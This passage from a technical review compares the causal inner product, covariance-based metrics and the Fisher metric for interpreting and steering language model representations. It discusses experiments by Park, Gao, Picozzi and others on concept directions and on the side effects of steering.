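Acharya and colleagues suggest that the transformer rotates concepts from one part of the space to the other as it processes a text. Park and colleagues' theory offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the contrast. In that theory, the steering direction, which acts on context embeddings, is Σ⁻¹ times the concept direction from word vectors. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each component by the variance along its axis, which shifts weight towards the low-variance axes. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 1, the concept direction (2, 1) has 80%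 of its squared length on the high-variance axis, while the steering direction (0.5, 1) has only 20% there.

This agreement is only qualitative. Acharya and colleagues feed each word to the model by itself, so the model uses the final hidden state for "queen" to predict what comes after "queen". A steering direction should instead come from comparing contexts where the next word is "queen" with contexts where it is "king". One could easily compute Σ⁻¹γ̄ for each concept and measure its cosine with the hidden-state direction.

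For hidden-state directions, the derivation supports Σ at the final layer and neither Σ nor Σ⁻¹ at earlier layers, so Σ⁻¹ working for word vectors is not a good reason to use it there.

"Low variance" also depends on the model's coordinates. We can rewrite the model so that its token covariance is the identity without changing its output. Every direction then has variance 1, so the distinction between high-variance and low-variance directions disappears. The pattern therefore describes the coordinates that training happened to produce. Those coordinates may still be informative, but the pattern lacks the invariance that motivated the causal inner product.

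A steering experiment in the same paper gives some evidence on whether the output covariance is informative at earlier layers. At the final layer, adding a unit vector along an eigenvector changes the token scores by amounts whose variance equals the eigenvalue, so high-variance directions should disturb the output more. Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into components along the top and bottom tenths of the eigenvectors, ranked by variance, and added each component at four layers, from 50% to 87% through the network. They measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

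| Model | Steering strength | Rise from high-variance component | Rise from low-variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 11% | 13% |

The high-variance component was not more disruptive in Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-3B. The output covariance therefore predicted which component would do more damage in three of five models, at strengths that Acharya and colleagues chose after seeing the full results. A metric with a reliable meaning at these layers should predict this more consistently.

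### Steering when separable concepts overlap

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, drop the requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular, because some concepts must overlap when a model has more independent concepts than dimensions. They still assume that each concept has a direction, and they ask how overlap affects steering.

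Gao and colleagues compare the hidden state for a prompt with the hidden state for the same prompt plus an instruction to express some concept, such as C++ syntax. The difference between the two is the ideal steering direction for that prompt, which they call its axis. A steering vector averaged over many prompts will have one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it. In their theory, the perpendicular part can help or hinder the concept, depending on which other concepts overlap with it. They summarise the perpendicular directions by a plane, divided into sectors where steering works well or badly, and the cylinder is named for this axis and plane.

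They tested this with 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, at two layers in each of Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For each concept, they computed steering vectors from up to 100 pairs of examples with and without the concept. Another language model judged whether each steered output expressed the concept, ignored it or was corrupted. Its labels matched a human annotator's for 94% of 102 outputs.

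Gao and colleagues shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector in 25 steps. When they kept more of it, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength, but the output also became corrupted sooner. They also compared prompts within each concept to see whether similar axes went with similar responses to steering. The correlation between the cosine of two prompts' axes and the difference in the steering strength those prompts needed was −0.034 and not statistically significant. They take this as support for their claim that the axis does not determine the favourable sectors.

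The trade-off in the first experiment does not require a cylinder, because an averaged steering vector may contain both helpful information about the concept and unrelated changes that damage the output. The missing correlation is also weak evidence for any particular geometry, since noise in the measured strengths would produce the same result.

Gao and colleagues support their claim about unpredictability with a proof. If there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, so the axis does not determine the mixture. But the network computes its output from the full hidden states, not from a list of concept strengths, so a method that used those states could predict more than the axis alone allows.

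Their most direct evidence for the shape comes from steering vectors optimised for individual prompts. In Gemma-2B-IT, three directions captured 95% of the variation among a prompt's optimised vectors. Part of this follows from the design, because every vector started as a multiple of the same difference vector. They also mapped the loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the target text:

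| Directions used for the cylinder | Range of average loss along the axis | Range of average loss around the plane |
|---|---|---|
| From optimised vectors | 6.05 | 0.51 |
| Random | 1.59 | 0.07 |

The optimised directions clearly have more structure than random ones, but the average loss varies only about a twelfth as much around the plane as along the axis. Averaging over prompts with different favourable sectors may hide some of the variation around the plane.

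None of this tests the causal inner product. Gao and colleagues never compute it, and they use "perpendicular" in the Euclidean sense. They also do not classify pairs of concepts as separable or inseparable. Their dimension argument does challenge the premise that one inner product can make all separable concepts perpendicular, but the steering results would look much the same if that premise were true. Directions that are perpendicular at the output could still interfere when added at layer 9, because the later layers are not linear.

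The first experiment could be adapted to test the metric at the final layer. For each prompt, one could split the steering vector with each inner product, Euclidean and causal, remove the perpendicular part, and compare how often the output becomes corrupted at the same success rate.

### Comparisons with other inner products

*Toward a Flexible Framework* compares Euclidean and covariance-based lengths, but the comparison was very unlikely to show a large difference. The choice of length affects only how much weight each example gets in a sum, so if the examples' differences point in similar directions, the two sums will also point in similar directions.

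*When Language Representations Interact* lists as a contribution that the covariance-adjusted inner product reduces overlap between language directions, but its heatmaps show only the causal inner product. Without the Euclidean values for the same directions, readers cannot tell how large the reduction was or whether it would also occur for random words.

Hu and colleagues report that their inner product, built from representational atoms, captures the atoms' distinguishability better than the Euclidean inner product does, but they do not compare it with the causal inner product. Their metric is closely related to whitening hidden states. If the atoms' coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the hidden states is proportional to BBᵀ, where B contains the atoms, so their metric, (BBᵀ)⁻¹, is proportional to the inverse of that covariance.

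Whitening the final-layer hidden states also provides a rival metric for word vectors. It corresponds to setting M = Cov(λ), the covariance of the context embeddings over a sample of texts. For two concept directions u and v,

uᵀCov(λ)v = Cov(uᵀλ, vᵀλ).

The right-hand side is the covariance between the two concepts' log-odds, up to positive factors, so the cosine between the directions is the correlation of those log-odds across texts. Under this metric, male⇒female and English⇒French are perpendicular if how French a text is doesn't correlate with the model's log-odds of feminine over masculine words.

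This rule is as invariant as the inverse token covariance. A reparameterisation changes Cov(λ) into A⁻ᵀCov(λ)A⁻¹, and the A's cancel when the concept directions change to Au and Av. Its angles can also be interpreted directly in terms of the model's behaviour. However, they depend on the sample of texts, which brings in the accidental correlations that Park and colleagues used the vocabulary to avoid.

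None of these studies compares the token covariance, the hidden-state covariance and the Euclidean metric on the same separable concepts. One could compare them by their side effects, using each metric to compute steering vectors from the same word pairs, scaling the vectors to produce the same change in held-out pairs for the target concept, and measuring the change in held-out pairs for other concepts. This would be more informative than checking only whether concept directions are perpendicular, because whitening the token vectors makes even random word differences nearly perpendicular.

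## Does a metric taken from the model's output probabilities need fewer choices?

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it predicts the next token. If researchers used these probabilities as the weights in the covariance, they would not have to choose between equal weights and corpus frequencies. The resulting covariance is the Fisher metric, which measures a small change in the context embedding by how much it changes the output probabilities.

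Park and colleagues moved towards this view in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, two years after publishing the causal inner product. They argue that the natural geometry of softmax models is information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a curved space. They also argue that a flat geometry, in which one inner product applies everywhere, cannot capture how these models encode meaning.

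### From the softmax to the Fisher metric

The starting point is the log-normaliser, the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

A(λ) = log Σ exp(λᵀγ(y)).

Its gradient is the expected token vector, the average of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's prediction:

φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ P(y | λ)γ(y).

Its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the same weights:

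∇²A(λ) = Σ P(y | λ)(γ(y) − φ(λ))(γ(y) − φ(λ))ᵀ = Cov_λ(γ).

This matrix is the Fisher metric. Its connection to the output comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions' probabilities. If the context embedding changes by a small vector δ, then

KL = A(λ + δ) − A(λ) − φ(λ)ᵀδ ≈ ½ δᵀCov_λ(γ)δ.

The change δ is therefore long if it raises the scores of some plausible tokens much more than others. Tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability hardly affect its length.

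The same change δ moves the expected token vector by about Cov_λ(γ)δ. If we substitute this into the formula, the KL divergence is half the squared length of that movement, measured with Cov_λ(γ)⁻¹ as the inner product.

Because the covariance changes with λ, two predictions can be joined by two different straight paths, one between their context embeddings and one between their expected token vectors. Park and colleagues demonstrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, so images take the place of tokens. Halfway between the context embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model favours a picture of a black-and-white dog, which partly fits both captions. Halfway between the two expected image vectors, its prediction is a mixture of the original two. If the covariance were the same everywhere, φ would be a linear function of λ plus a constant, and the two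 midpoints would coincide. This is good evidence against using one inner product for large movements, but one inner product may still be useful for comparing directions.

### The causal inner product as a special case

A short calculation, not taken from the papers, shows that the two metrics agree at one point, λ = 0. Every token has a score of 0 there, so all tokens are equally likely and Cov₀(γ) is the uniform covariance. Its inverse, the causal inner product with D = I, is therefore the Fisher metric at that point, expressed on the token side.

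This gives causal length a concrete meaning. Suppose the model assigns every token the same probability, and its expected token vector then moves by a small fraction ε of "queen" minus "king". The KL divergence between the predictions before and after the move is about ε²/2 times the squared causal length of "queen" minus "king". The calculation also gives a reason to set D to the identity, which Park and colleagues' original theorem does not, but that reason applies only if there is already a reason to choose λ = 0.

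There are some reasons to choose the zero vector as that point. It is the only point at which the model gives every token the same probability, provided the differences between token vectors span the space. Finding it requires no sample of texts, and a reparameterisation leaves it in place, since multiplying zero by any matrix gives zero.

The model never makes a prediction from a context embedding of λ = 0. In LLaMA-2, the final normalisation step prevents any text from producing this embedding, and real predictions usually concentrate on a small part of the vocabulary. In a model that adds a separate bias to each token's score, λ = 0 does not give all tokens equal probability.

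The choice of point can matter a lot, as in a version of the toy model where "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" is at (1, 0) and "roi" is at (0, 1), but "reine" has no token of its own. The table gives the angle between male⇒female and English⇒French under Cov_λ(γ)⁻¹.

| Context embedding | P(king) | P(queen) | P(roi) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 60° |
| (2, 1) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 37° |
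| (−2, −1) | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 80° |

If "reine" were restored at (1, 1), sex and language would be independent in every prediction, so the angle would be 90 degrees in every context, but real vocabularies are not this regular.

### Chentsov's uniqueness theorem

The Fisher metric has a uniqueness theorem that the causal inner product lacks. N. N. Chentsov proved that, up to scale, it is the only metric on probability distributions that is invariant under sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the outcome that loses no information about which distribution produced it. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates the theorem for finite sets of outcomes, such as a model's vocabulary.

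For example, suppose we split "king" into two tokens and choose between them by tossing a coin. The toss doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so merging the two tokens back into one loses no information about that prediction. Chentsov's premise is that splitting and merging tokens this way should not change any length or angle.

Picozzi (2026) sketches the proof in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. When all outcomes are equally likely, swapping any two of them must leave the metric unchanged, and this symmetry determines the metric up to a constant factor. Splitting outcomes into equally likely parts extends the result to every distribution with rational probabilities. For example, if two outcomes have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, splitting the likelier one in half gives three equally likely outcomes. Continuity then extends the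 result to all other distributions.

*Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) gives a version with a different premise, that randomly altering the outcomes must never increase a length. Both versions consider distributions in general, whereas a language model with fixed unembedding vectors can produce only some of them. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, proves a version for families of this kind, provided the token vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane. Applied to a language model, his premises are:

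- If we draw n independent tokens from the same prediction instead of one, squared lengths increase by a factor of n.
- If we replace those n tokens by the average of their unembedding vectors, lengths stay the same.
- Lengths satisfy a mild continuity condition.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many token vectors is approximately normally distributed around φ(λ), with a spread that depends only on Cov_λ(γ). Dowty uses this to show that the metric must be a multiple of the Fisher metric.

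None of these premises involves concepts. The causal inner product starts from the requirement that separable concepts be perpendicular, while Chentsov's theorem starts from the information in an outcome and sets no requirement on the angles between concepts. Only the statistical premises single out the Fisher metric. Invariance under reparameterisation does not, because, as Picozzi points out, every metric has this property if it changes correctly with the coordinates.

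Chentsov's theorem also gives little support to the choice of λ = 0, because fixing equal weights gives up the invariance the theorem depends on. Splitting "king" in two with a coin toss leaves its total probability unchanged, so the Fisher metric at that prediction stays the same. But the uniform covariance then includes "king" twice, which changes the cosine between sex and language from 0 to −0.17 in the four-word toy model.

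The Fisher metric has a weakness of its own here, because the theorem treats tokens as interchangeable labels. The Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions under this metric, is

2 arccos Σ √(p(y)q(y)).

A prediction that puts all its probability on "king" is at distance π from one that puts it all on "queen", and at the same distance from one that puts it all on "toaster". Picozzi acknowledges that relations such as gender and tense move probability between disjoint sets of tokens, and that describing this movement requires a further metric on the tokens. Park and colleagues designed the causal inner product for these same relations.

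### Dual steering

Park and colleagues use information geometry to steer a model rather than to compare concepts. They start with a linear probe, a vector β and an offset b that predict a binary concept W from the context embedding:

P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(βᵀλ + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Steering should bring βᵀλ to a chosen value c while changing the prediction as little as possible. This means minimising the KL divergence from the original prediction, at λ₀, to the new one, at λ.

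The gradient of this divergence is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, it has zero dot product with every movement that keeps βᵀλ at c, so it must be a multiple of β:

φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Dual steering therefore adds the probe to the expected token vector instead of the context embedding. For a small step ε, the context embedding changes by the vector Δλ that solves

Cov_λ(γ)Δλ = εβ.

If β is a concept direction γ̄ and the starting point is λ = 0, the first step of dual steering is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, the steering vector of the causal inner product. Dual steering then recomputes the covariance as the prediction changes.

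The second part of the theorem concerns unrelated outputs. Park and colleagues divide the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens, such as "friend". They assume that the concept's probability divides every pair in the same proportion. The KL divergence is then the sum of a term for the concept and a term for everything else. The probe fixes the concept term, so minimising the divergence also minimises the change in everything else.

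In the earlier example with "king", "queen" and "friend" at one third each, raising only the score of "queen" by 2 cut the probability of "friend" to 0.11. Dual steering to the same log-odds between "queen" and "king" gives 0.08 for "king", 0.59 for "queen" and 0.33 for "friend", so the probability of the neutral token doesn't change.

If scores are plain dot products, the assumption about pairs generally requires the difference between the two words' vectors to have the same length and direction in every pair, while the definition of a concept direction only requires the differences to be parallel. Park and colleagues note that dual and Euclidean steering behave differently even when the assumption fails, but the guarantee for unrelated outputs then no longer applies.

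### What the experiments found

Park and colleagues tested dual steering at the output layer of Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2. They computed each probe by averaging context embeddings, or expected token vectors, over texts with the target attribute and subtracting the same average over texts without it. They measured three side effects as the concept's probability rose: the total probability of the counterfactual pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of off-target outputs.

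Dual steering did better on all three measures than Euclidean steering, which adds the probe to the context embedding. The tests included English⇒French in Gemma and changes from yellow to green shapes and from carrots to broccoli in MetaCLIP-2. In one Gemma example, the text called for a verb such as "maintain". Euclidean steering towards the third person shifted much of the probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way, while dual steering shifted probability directly to "maintains".

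Dual steering had a smaller advantage with probes made from context embeddings. With these probes, Euclidean steering also preserved the total probability of the pairs and kept the KL divergence low for several concepts, although the rankings could still change considerably. A difference between context embeddings is already the right type of vector to add to a context embedding, so some of dual steering's advantage with the other probes may come from avoiding a type mismatch. The causal inner product also avoids this mismatch. Park and colleagues did not compare dual steering with the fixed matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹, so their results do not show how much recomputing the covariance helps.

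*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to earlier layers. Its metric at an earlier layer is JᵀCov_λ(γ)J, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the final context embedding responds to a small change at that layer. The causal inner product's derivation does not provide a metric for earlier layers.

They tested three changes of verb form, with a control that used the same probe but replaced the Fisher metric with the Euclidean one. At equal changes in the concept, the control's off-target KL divergence was higher by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The Fisher version did better in 80%, 70% and 87% of cases, respectively. The results for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

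Picozzi's September 2026 preprint covers more models and objectives. Across 11 models, Euclidean steering caused on average about 12 times as much off-target divergence as Fisher steering a quarter of the way through the network, and 6.6 times as much three quarters of the way through. A formula computed before each intervention predicted these ratios well, with a median measured-to-predicted ratio of 0.967. An advantage for Fisher steering is unsurprising, because it minimises an approximation of output divergence, which the test measures. Picozzi proves that, for small steps, the Euclidean step never gives a lower value of the quantity being minimised, so the informative findings are the size of the advantage and how predictable it is.

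Picozzi gave ten models the same texts, computed the Fisher–Rao distances between each model's predictions, and compared how the models ranked those distances. The average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers. This supports the view that outputs are a more stable basis for geometry than hidden states. But models that predict text well should make similar predictions anyway, and the comparison does not test whether they agree on the angle between two concepts.

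### The choices that remain

| Choice | Causal inner product | Fisher metric and dual steering |
|---|---|---|
| Token weights | Equal, by convention | The model's own probabilities |
| Free diagonal D | The identity, by convention | None |
| Context | None | One text, or a set of texts to average over |
| Damping | Rarely necessary for the full vocabulary | Necessary when the prediction is concentrated |
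| Concept | Word pairs | A probe |
| What should stay unchanged | Separable concepts | Neutral tokens and the shared meaning of each pair |

Whether the Fisher metric needs fewer choices depends on the task. It is an improvement for an engineer who wants to edit one prediction, because the text supplies the context and the model supplies the weights. But a researcher who wants to know whether male⇒female is perpendicular to English⇒French in general will get a different answer for each text.

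A single answer requires averaging, and there is more than one way to do it. One can average the Fisher metrics of many texts, or average the predictions first and then compute one covariance. In the three-word toy model, using the contexts (2, 1) and (−2, −1), averaging the metrics gives an angle of 57 degrees and averaging the predictions gives 64. In general,

covariance under the average prediction = average of Cov_λ(γ) + covariance of φ(λ),

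where the averages and the last covariance are over texts. If the model's predictions are accurate on average, its average prediction over a corpus matches the corpus's token frequencies. Averaging the predictions therefore leads back to frequency weights, along with the accidental correlations that Park and colleagues wanted to keep out. Averaging the metrics removes the last term but still depends on the corpus.

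Picozzi's experiment on reusable steering vectors shows that the choice of texts matters. Picozzi computed each vector from four donor prompts and applied it to eight new ones, with a Fisher metric averaged over four reference prompts to limit side effects. The average change on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 settings. Side effects on the reference prompts' continuations were about three to six times smaller than with Euclidean steering, and at most half as large as with a Fisher metric averaged over the donor prompts. Because the test used continuations of the same prompts that defined the metric, it does not show how well the vectors preserve behaviour on other text.

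Damping is harder to avoid than it was with equal weights. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the predicted tokens hardly vary in sex, so the covariance has almost no inverse along male⇒female. Park and colleagues therefore solve

(Cov_λ(γ) + αI)v = β

and step along v, with α tuned to 0.005 for both models. If the variances in the directions that make up β are far below α, v is approximately β/α, which is Euclidean steering. So the method can start out Euclidean when the model is most confident.

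Adding αI makes the result depend on the coordinates, as does adding the constant τ to the uniform covariance. Picozzi tested this on 12 prompts in Pythia-410M by transforming the final hidden states with invertible matrices. Using a new identity matrix after each transformation changed the steering direction by a median relative error of 1.23. Transforming the original identity matrix along with the hidden states removed the discrepancy, apart from rounding error. This makes the calculation consistent but still gives the original coordinates a special role. Picozzi calls the damping and its reference matrix "an explicit modelling choice".

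The theorem also assumes that the probe has already been chosen. Park and colleagues write that it is generally unclear what makes a probe ideal, and their probes did not meet the theorem's condition. At the same probe reading, the concept probability was usually lower under dual steering than for ordinary texts, so the reading alone did not determine the probability.

The division into pairs again depends on a word list. For Gemma, Park and colleagues used the language model Claude to generate more than 300 pairs. To build the probes, they selected texts whose three most likely next tokens all belonged to the same side of those pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They also had to merge some pairs because, for example, "buy" and "purchase" both become "acheter" in French. A different list would change which tokens count as neutral, and therefore the measured side effects.
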